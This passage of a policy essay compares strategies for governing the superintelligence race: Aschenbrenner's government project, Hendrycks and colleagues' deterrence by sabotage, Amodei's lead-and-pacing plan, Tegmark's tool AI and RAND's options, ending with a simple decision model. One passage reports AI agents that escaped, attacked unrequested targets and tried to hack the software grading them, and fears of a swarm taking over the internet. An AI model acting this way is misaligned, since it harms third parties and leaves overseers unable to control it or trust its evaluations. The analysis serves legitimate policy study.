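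A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work in rooms designed for state secrets. They would undergo strict vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and guards would protect them like military bases. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the weights from private companies even after a crash effort to improve their defences. Reducing the chance of theft to below 10 per cent would take something close to a government project.

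He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for the decisions officials might face. For example, they might have to decide whether to delay a training run for three months because safety tests were ambiguous, just as intelligence reports indicated that China had stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government would choose well, but he trusts competing startups even less. He wants a public chain of command for what he regards as a weapon. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the first dangers had passed, much as Boeing used its experience of building bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

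In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would share the work with a coalition of democracies. His model is the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear research and promised not to use the resulting weapons without each other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other allies would contribute their industry. Dubach found that no such coalition, merger or vast appropriation existed by May 2026, although some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines had not yet passed.

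### The offer to everyone else

The coalition would offer other countries a deal modelled on nuclear nonproliferation. If they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules, the coalition would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to use superintelligence against them. Aschenbrenner would offer China such a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. He expects China to accept because it would have no better choice.

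He says that American leadership is the only approach to nonproliferation that has been shown to work. The nuclear record is less favourable than he suggests. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons and Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting them.

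Aschenbrenner could answer that the owner of a superintelligence could prevent a rival from catching up, which the United States could not do in 1946. But if the American advantage were that great, China could not enforce the American promise to leave it alone, and so would have little reason to trust the offer.

### Whether the argument helps to create the race

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim about the project is "descriptive". He thinks the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. Some critics consider this misleading, because governments can make such a prediction come true if it persuades them to race.

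They draw on securitisation theory, which is used in international relations to explain how an issue becomes a matter of national security. According to the theory, influential people have to convince others that something threatens their survival and justifies measures that normal politics would not allow, because the facts alone do not settle this. What they identify as the threat then affects the response. Governments have a reason to restrain one another if they regard superintelligence itself as the enemy, but if they regard China as the enemy, the United States has a reason to hurry.

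In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears compared ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, from the control of atomic energy to the loss of biodiversity. He concluded that they tended to fail when the great powers put national survival first. Some succeeded at least in part, including efforts to protect the ozone layer and restrict biological weapons. Critics conclude that Aschenbrenner has chosen the approach with the worse record. Ten cases cannot settle the matter, because countries may cooperate more easily on problems that offer little military advantage.

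The critics also doubt that a government would spend its lead on safety after years of treating AI as a race. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A government with a two-year lead in AI could likewise believe that its lead was only two months.

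Some evidence suggests that the essays had influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, but it "hit the mainstream" when Aschenbrenner published them. In his defence, governments had already noticed the military value of AI. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, well before the essays appeared. Someone who expects a dangerous race may also do more good by preparing for it than by keeping quiet.

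This defence works for the forecast that governments will become involved, but it does not cover the rest of what he asks for, because governments could take AI seriously without doing any of it. He urges officials to start the project early, tells laboratories to put the national interest first, and rejects a treaty before either government has tried to negotiate one.

Aschenbrenner expects the race to create "tremendous" incentives to strike first. A country falling behind would want to disable its rival's data centres before superintelligence gave the rival an unbeatable defence. He would protect the American sites against attack and offer China a deal to prevent a desperate attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer only once an American victory was clear, and China would have the strongest reason to attack before then.

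## The case for deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner's plan would give China a motive to strike first, and Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on that motive. They expect that if any state uses an AI project to seek a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting dominance over all others, its rivals will disable the project. They argue that knowing this in advance may deter every state from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower strikes first because the other could still destroy it in return.

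### The strategies they reject

Supporters of a hands-off strategy want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They oppose mandatory tests for dangerous abilities, would sell chips to anyone who can pay, and favour publishing the weights of advanced models. They believe AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the strategy indefensible as security policy, because the same models could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids. Hendrycks said in an interview that attackers have the advantage when the target is critical infrastructure (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025).

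A voluntary moratorium would stop development either at once or when tests revealed a dangerous ability. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because of military demand and the lack of verification. They object to its being voluntary, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations.

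Hendrycks and colleagues give the most attention to the monopoly strategy, in which one project gets far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone else. A congressional commission had proposed an American version, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They object that China would act before the project succeeded, because waiting would mean accepting either permanent American dominance or the risk that the Americans lost control of the AI. China could avoid both by attacking the project.

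Secrecy would not protect the project either. Hendrycks told Frazier that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. In a post announcing *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (Hendrycks, 2025), he also points out that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. A government that excluded them would lose much of the talent it needed to stay ahead.

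He also thought the plan had come too late. Aschenbrenner had assumed in 2024 that the United States could build a comfortable lead. By March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Hendrycks thought the United States and China were too close for either to count on a lead.

A US superintelligence project could leave the country worse off even if it escaped sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one outcome in which the United States outpaces China and keeps control of its AI, but the research produces neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

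### Why rivals would want to stop the project

The argument for sabotage rests on the claim that a superintelligence would endanger the rivals of the state that builds it, whether or not that state keeps control. An uncontrolled system would endanger every country, including those that had no part in building it, and a state that kept control could use the system against its rivals. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds.

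*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument published in TIME the same week as the paper, describes a hypothetical case in which China leads the United States and is about to start a process in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. The United States would be in danger whether or not Beijing could control the result, and might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin could be expected to reason the same way about an American project.

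Russia and China can deter an American attack because enough of their nuclear weapons would survive to strike back. A controlled superintelligence would give its owner a strategic monopoly only if it could overcome that kind of deterrent. Hendrycks calls this "a high bar", but he thinks several inventions might meet it, including the submarine-finding sensors and missile defences that Aschenbrenner describes. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the speed at which a superintelligence could produce new weapons matters more than any particular weapon, because a rival that countered one might already be facing the next.

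These weapons are as speculative here as in Aschenbrenner's essays. His argument depends on the weapons working, because he expects the United States to win with them, but the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues requires only that rival governments fear they might work. A government that saw a one-in-five chance of losing its nuclear deterrent could still decide that the risk was too great to accept.

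The case for deterrence also depends less on how hard alignment is than the case for a halt does. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 10 per cent sees a 90 per cent chance that its project will make it dominant, while its rival sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of being dominated. If alignment research cut the risk to 1 per cent, the project would become more attractive to the government and no less threatening to the rival. States could therefore disagree about whether AI will escape control and still agree that they must not let anyone else build superintelligence alone.

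Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure a rival such as Russia. A rival that trusted the winner might be less alarmed. Allies might object too, since they would share the danger if the United States lost control of the superintelligence.

The dilemma gives states a reason to attack only some advanced AI projects, and Hendrycks distinguishes them by what the AI can do. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would be most dangerous in the hands of terrorists, so the superpowers would have a common interest in keeping it from them. An AI that could locate another superpower's submarines would threaten them and might provoke sabotage. He worries most about an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People would also be most likely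 to lose control at this stage.

### How much risk a race could make acceptable

Each government that started a recursion would have to decide what chance of losing control to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues take their standard from the first atomic bomb test, for which Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. By their account, calculations put the chance below that limit and the test went ahead.

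They say a recursion could be justified if its risk were demonstrably that low, but they doubt governments in a race would wait for proof. During the Cold War, some Americans said "better dead than Red", meaning they would rather risk nuclear war than submit to communism. Leaders who felt the same way about losing an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

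The danger would grow with the number of competitors. If two states each started a recursion with an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 per cent, and with five states it would be 41 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a worldwide game of Russian roulette. No single government would have chosen the total risk, and people in countries with no AI project would also bear it.

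The comparison with 1945 is limited because Compton's colleagues could use known physics to estimate the chance of igniting the atmosphere, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI would behave after redesigning itself many times. Until such a theory exists, no developer could show that a recursion met the standard, so anyone who applied the standard strictly would have to forbid recursion.

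### The escalation ladder

Rivals would have several ways to interfere with a project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them as an escalation ladder, a list of hostile steps in order of severity:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how close it is to finishing.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project, so that training goes badly and the developers may not know why.
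3. **Overt cyberattack.** A state disrupts a data centre or its power supply in a way that the victim is bound to notice.
4. **Physical attack.** A state destroys data centres with conventional weapons.
5. **Wider hostilities.** A state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Stuxnet shows that a state can set back a closely guarded programme without starting a war. It is a less helpful model of deterrence because its makers kept it secret, and a secret attack can delay a project without warning anyone against starting another. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want every state to know that its rivals are prepared to sabotage a dangerous project, even if the details stay secret.

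Hendrycks and his co-authors would like states to stay on the lower steps of escalation. Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", since a cyberattack could stop a project with less risk of war. He and his co-authors want governments to improve their spying and their ability to carry out such cyberattacks, so that nobody has to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing. The higher steps remain as a threat in case the lower ones fail.

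### Why data centres would stay exposed

Deterrence by sabotage would fail if a state could make its AI project invulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think no state can do so soon enough. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, and the buildings that hold them are large, hot and easy to find. Existing defences cannot reliably protect a building above ground from hypersonic missiles.

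A government could put the data centre deep underground. They estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long, adding several years, and that the project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. Engineers would have to find a way to remove the heat, and replacing outdated chips would be difficult. The data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Rivals would see the digging and could attack, or threaten something else the government valued, long before the computers were running.

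Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the chip supply is another weakness, because powerful states could block access to the best AI hardware for months or years. They also call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". Fixing all these weaknesses would take so much time and money that a state might fall behind in the race. It would also give rivals clear evidence of the state's intentions while its project was still vulnerable.

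This reasoning applies if superintelligence requires huge, visible facilities. Better algorithms would gradually weaken it by allowing smaller projects, which are easier to hide and protect. They would weaken a treaty's compute limits for the same reason.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues draw on nuclear history for the idea that shared vulnerability can be stabilising. In the 1960s both superpowers worked on anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. These defences could also help a country attack, because it could destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground in a first strike and intercept the few that survived. Fearing this, its enemy might attack first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited these defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

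A fortified data centre would have a similar effect. It would let its owner begin a recursion without fear of interruption, so rivals might attack before it was finished. Even a rumour of one could alarm them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree not to fortify their largest AI projects.

In other respects the two kinds of deterrence work differently. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the name largely to allude to MAD, and he and Khoja set out the main differences:

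| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI deterrence (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | An attempt to dominate through superintelligence |
| What the other side does | Retaliates after the attack | Disables the project before it succeeds |
| Whether the victim must identify the attacker | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, because the risk of sabotage deters whoever causes it |
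| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify a more stable arrangement |

Because MAIM relies on acting first, Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran is much weaker than the United States, and MAIM is meant to restrain powers that could do each other great harm. Nuclear deterrence would still apply between them, giving a state that is considering sabotage a reason to be careful and the victim a reason not to respond with all-out war.

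### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM will arise by default. Governments can spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks without signing an agreement, and once their leaders understand what superintelligence could do, they will want to stop rivals from getting it first. But an unmanaged standoff would be dangerous, because a government might attack a harmless project by mistake or take limited sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make such errors less likely.

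Governments should first tell each other what would provoke them and how they might respond. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers, as the clearest red line. If a rival state were running one, they write, disruption would "clearly be warranted". They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Critics doubt both that estimate and the clarity of the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments could refine their red lines through continuing talks.

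Hendrycks also argues that the largest data centres should be far from cities. This applies to AI the nuclear principle of city avoidance, in which planners came to prefer military bases to population centres as targets. If a data centre shares its power station with a city, an attack on the electricity supply could leave millions of people without power, and their government would be under pressure to retaliate. An attack on an isolated site would do less harm to bystanders and be easier to recognise as an attack on the AI project alone.

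Transparency would help states avoid attacking the wrong target. Most data centres run ordinary services, and a government that could not distinguish these from data centres used in a bid for dominance might attack an ordinary one or miss the real danger. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections. As a precedent, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military forces.

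The case for deterrence by sabotage leads Hendrycks to the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice on security. Aschenbrenner wants to keep China from learning anything about the leading American project, because theft would destroy the project's lead. Hendrycks wants laboratories to be able to keep out terrorists and resist disloyal employees, but he considers protection against a superpower extremely difficult and much less important. He told Frazier that such protection would take many years, drive away staff and make the standoff less stable, since a rival that could no longer see what was happening might assume the worst. His position makes sense only if no state is trying to win outright, because a state that relied on its lead, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would have to keep its rival from watching.

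Inspections would still expose commercial and military secrets, which governments would be reluctant to share. As a more speculative measure, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors. An AI would examine the code and activity inside a data centre and report only whether the facility was following the rules, perhaps with a single yes or no. The parties could then erase the AI so that it did not retain what it had seen, as a human inspector would. Both sides would still have to be sure that the AI was honest and that nobody had tampered with it, which is itself a problem of alignment and security.

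Hendrycks and Khoja also mention joint off-switches, which would let more than one state shut down an AI project. A government worried about a rival's work could then stop it without hacking or bombing. This would require the cooperation of the state whose project was at risk, whereas the minimal form of MAIM needs only spies and hackers. They expect the threat of sabotage to eventually move governments from a standoff towards such agreements, because a state that allows inspection is less likely to lose an expensive project to a mistaken attack.

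### Terrorists and economic strength

Deterrence does not work on people who have little to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues add a policy of nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track uranium, record who owns them and punish smuggling. Companies would guard model weights against theft and build in safeguards against misuse. China and the United States could both support these measures, since neither gains if terrorists can make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a policy of competitiveness, under which states would compete in ways that do not threaten one another's survival. The United States would make more drones, use AI in its armed forces, write laws for AI agents and prepare for the political effects of automation. It would also manufacture more AI chips at home, since most of its supply comes from Taiwan. Hendrycks told Frazier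 that many forecasters saw at least a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese invasion of the island within the decade.

### Prediction, advice and the authors' interests

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a prediction about how states will behave, and say they are not advocating attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks wrote in a March 2025 summary that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. A later version softened this to say that they may threaten to do so.

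Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the claim that states will use sabotage from the claim that this would be a good basis for policy. Someone could accept the first and reject the second. The TIME article makes both claims, and recommends that the United States expand its capacity for cyberattacks and warn rivals that a destabilising project will "provoke retaliation". One reader of Hendrycks's post complained that the paper, like *Situational Awareness*, treated a preferred outcome as inevitable. Hendrycks acknowledged to Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms.

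All three authors have a stake in how governments respond. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and he told Frazier that he also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The center campaigns for the strategy and urges policymakers in a statement to "put this strategy into action". It also funds AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and where he and Khoja answered their critics. Schmidt used to run Google, one of the companies that would be subject to the rules.

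Wang's position has changed the most. When the paper appeared, he ran Scale AI, which had helped to develop almost every leading model, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*. In June 2025 he became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg announced the appointment in a memo, writing that superintelligence was "coming into sight" (Fortune, 2025). Wang still held the post in October 2026, when *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) described Meta's investment as a bet of more than $100 billion.

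This does not contradict the paper, which asks states to deter bids for dominance but does not ask companies to stop developing AI. Hendrycks said he did not expect companies to stop voluntarily. But he and Khoja write that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, which they want states to deter. Wang therefore has a financial interest in what governments decide to deter.

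## The case for holding a lead and using it to slow down

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to become dominant. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants democracies to stay ahead of China anyway and use part of their lead to proceed more cautiously. In his plan, private companies would continue to build the most advanced systems. Governments would keep the best chips out of China, test the companies' models and help limit how fast those models improve.

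Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead large enough to allow a delay, but he thought only a government project could protect that lead. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He wants checks on both and does not ask for a government project.

### How democracies would stay ahead

Amodei first described the strategy, which he called the "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who opposes it, quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported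 it. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated, and would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a strong form of AGI. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The June essay compares a nation three years behind in such AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Like Aschenbrenner's use of the Gulf War, the comparison illustrates a military advantage but gives no evidence that AI would produce one.

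Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that the right policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, but Anthropic thinks they have too few chips to keep up unaided. It says they stay close by smuggling American chips or renting them in data centres abroad. They also use "distillation", here meaning that they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to use an American model and train their own models on its answers.

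Anthropic wants the government to close these routes and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. It expects the lead to grow once the routes are closed. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a country with more chips also improves its algorithms faster. AI systems that do research would strengthen this effect.

Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic presents the lead as a safety measure, because a close race would discourage companies from testing carefully and governments from regulating. A long lead over China would relieve only part of that pressure, because Anthropic's closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are American, and the three companies could still race each other.

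### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Amodei's policy on chips has changed little since 2024, but his view of how fast democracies should go has changed a great deal.

In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but he asked for limited rules. He rejected the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because he thought models absorb many humanlike motives from their training text rather than pursuing one narrow goal. He accepted the weaker claim that training produces strange, unpredictable behaviour, some of which could be persistent and destructive. He wrote that much stronger measures might become necessary, but only with better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

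By June he thought the evidence justified binding rules. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and combine them into attacks, which had convinced him that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft. Independent testers would examine advanced models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

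The same month, Anthropic published data on how much of its research AI was doing. The company said the ability to slow AI development worldwide would "likely be a good thing", according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. It also said a pause by one company would mainly give another company the lead, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

Employees of the leading companies then petitioned for international tools to pace automated AI development. Their petition, Pacing the Frontier, had 1,134 signatures by July 28, 2026, 267 of them anonymous, according to a list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the signatures, 533 came from Anthropic employees and 330 from OpenAI employees. The signatures show that many people close to the work wanted a way to slow it, but signing did not commit their employers to anything.

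Amodei took up the petition's phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was the escape of OpenAI's agents earlier in the year. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of them had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the software that graded their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

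He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers much more, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to the 2023 pause letter, but if delay is most useful when models are already nearly dangerous, a developer who misjudges their abilities may slow down too late.

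His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because the law makes some kinds of coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

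Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent fully recursive self-improvement. His position is close to that of Hendrycks and Khoja, who treat fully automated recursion as the clearest red line. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

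### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. He argues that the entente would start a "suicide race", which both sides would lose if either finished. Like MIRI, he bases this on the problem of control, since he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. He also argues that a Western attempt to scale quickly would almost guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would neglect safety to win.

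He would replace the race with a policy of "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals, such as developing medicines or driving cars. Companies could build as much of it as they liked, provided it met national safety standards. Developers would have to hold off on AGI until they could quantify its risk and show that it was low enough. He notes that jet engines fail less than once in a million hours. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to do the same.

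Nobody can yet measure the chance that an AGI will escape control, so a strict standard would in effect halt AGI development, just as Compton's limit would rule out a recursion. A government that thought the danger exaggerated would have little reason to adopt such a standard, and Tegmark's appeal to self-interest would not persuade it.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, recommends extending the American lead to gain negotiating leverage and time to manage risks, while also working on verification and diplomacy. If China accepted limits, the United States would have the means to check compliance. If China refused because it did not fear the risks, American companies could still slow down for a while without falling behind.

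Anthropic and Tegmark agree that a close race would be dangerous, so the case for holding a lead depends largely on whether the United States can gain a long one without provoking China to race harder. They also weigh the dangers differently. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than loss of control will accept more risk to stay ahead. Tegmark has since described a camp of people concerned with AI safety who think superintelligence is inevitable and so would rather their own side built it.

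### Asking a rival to slow down

Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But if China kept up its pace, the extra year or two he wants would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028. A lead of several months would not cover even one year. He therefore needs chip controls that slow China too, or China's agreement.

Distillation could reduce how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Chinese laboratories that learn from American models would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. Anthropic wants to stop distillation. That would slow China, but it would also make Chinese progress depend less on American progress.

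Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. This is plausible up to a point, because a country that is falling behind benefits from a limit that stops the gap from growing. But the coalition Amodei described in 2024 would use its advantage to gain military superiority, and in June 2026 he still wanted its members to share chips and deny them to adversaries. China would have to accept being weaker and trust the stronger side not to exploit that. A larger lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, but it would also give China more reason to catch up by any available means, or to attempt the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

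Anthropic's own work makes it harder for the company to reassure Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A commentary from Fudan University describes Anthropic's restrictions on military use as a protective layer around its deep ties with the American military. One commentary does not establish what Chinese leaders think, but they could easily read an appeal from Anthropic as part of the competition.

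The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that governance of risks this large must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Amodei would like the whole world to join his coalition eventually, but newcomers would have to meet its standards.

The United States and China have cooperated on a small scale. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the steps but insisted that the United States keep its export controls. A hotline does not require either side to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on a speed limit on AI development. Such a limit might also be harder to verify than a halt, because large training runs would continue and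 inspectors would have to judge how much each one improved the models.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from many of the policies it supports. The *2028* paper recommends that the government restrict Chinese competitors' access to chips, act against companies that copy American models, and promote exports of American AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it went public in November.

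Pacing could also help Anthropic. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that every company observed could protect the leader's position. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

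The proposals could also hurt Anthropic, since a regulator could block its models and resident evaluators could report its failures. Amodei acknowledges that the company's strategy of staying ahead gives it more influence over other companies' safety practices but also accelerates the field. His commercial interest does not make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits and check compliance.

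### RAND's case for keeping options open

RAND, a research institute that advises the American government, doubts that anyone yet knows which strategy is best. In September 2026 it proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which would have the United States spend money now so that it could still choose later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the plan. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The strategy has four lines of work:

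1. Build a society that can live with advanced AI, by investing in safety research, protecting people's ability to make their own decisions, sharing the benefits and preparing for disruption.
2. Build the means to govern AI, including ways to track compute and the most advanced systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and expert regulators.
3. Reform the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security institutions so that they can use AI and cope with the changes it brings.
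4. Help citizens, companies and officials to respond, through better information, wider understanding of AI and emergency plans.

RAND compares seven broad strategies for governments. Three aim at coexistence with advanced AI. The United States could dominate its development, build safe superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare through informal coordination and voluntary commitments. Two others, a verifiable global moratorium and "deterrence", aim to prevent the danger, and a sixth would build hardened settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. The seventh, acceleration, relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. RAND's "deterrence" differs from MAIM because the United States would halt its own frontier development and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes.

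The choice depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether controls can suppress a rival's programme. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

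Some of these options will not remain available for long. Each year, better algorithms make a moratorium harder to enforce, and an attempt at dominance could destroy the trust that a joint project with China would require. The most useful early investments are therefore those that several strategies need. Verification technology would help with a moratorium, a joint project or Amodei's pacing, whereas a larger lead would help some strategies and make others harder.

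In April, RAND published a different proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It rejects an all-out race and aims to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues would object if that meant fortifying the largest AI projects.

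## Which premises lead to which prescription

People who agree that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe may still disagree about a few other probabilities, such as the chance that a rival would keep an agreement. A small calculation shows that these disagreements are enough to lead them to recommend opposite policies.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a government scores each outcome by how much it would lose. A catastrophe costs 1, and building a superintelligence that it controls costs 0. A rival's dominance costs *r*, which lies somewhere in between. Three probabilities matter:

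- *p* is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it.
- *w* is the chance that the government wins a race.
- *q* is the chance that the rival carries on if the government halts alone.

A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If it does not, the rival may still win. The expected loss from racing is therefore:

*R* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)*r*

A government that halts alone loses nothing if its rival also stops. If the rival carries on, it will either lose control or become dominant, so the expected loss from halting alone is:

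*H* = *q*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*]

Let *r* be 0.5, so that a rival's dominance is half as bad as a catastrophe, and let *w* be 0.8. The results for three levels of alarm are:

| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Loss from racing | Loss from halting alone if the rival is certain to carry on | Racing is better if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

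A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent should race unless it thinks its rival will probably stop too. At 80 per cent, it should halt unless it is almost sure that its rival will carry on. The choice also depends on *r*. At *p* = 0.3, a government that considers a rival's dominance as bad as extinction should race if *q* exceeds 0.44. If it considers dominance only a tenth as bad, the threshold rises to 0.85.

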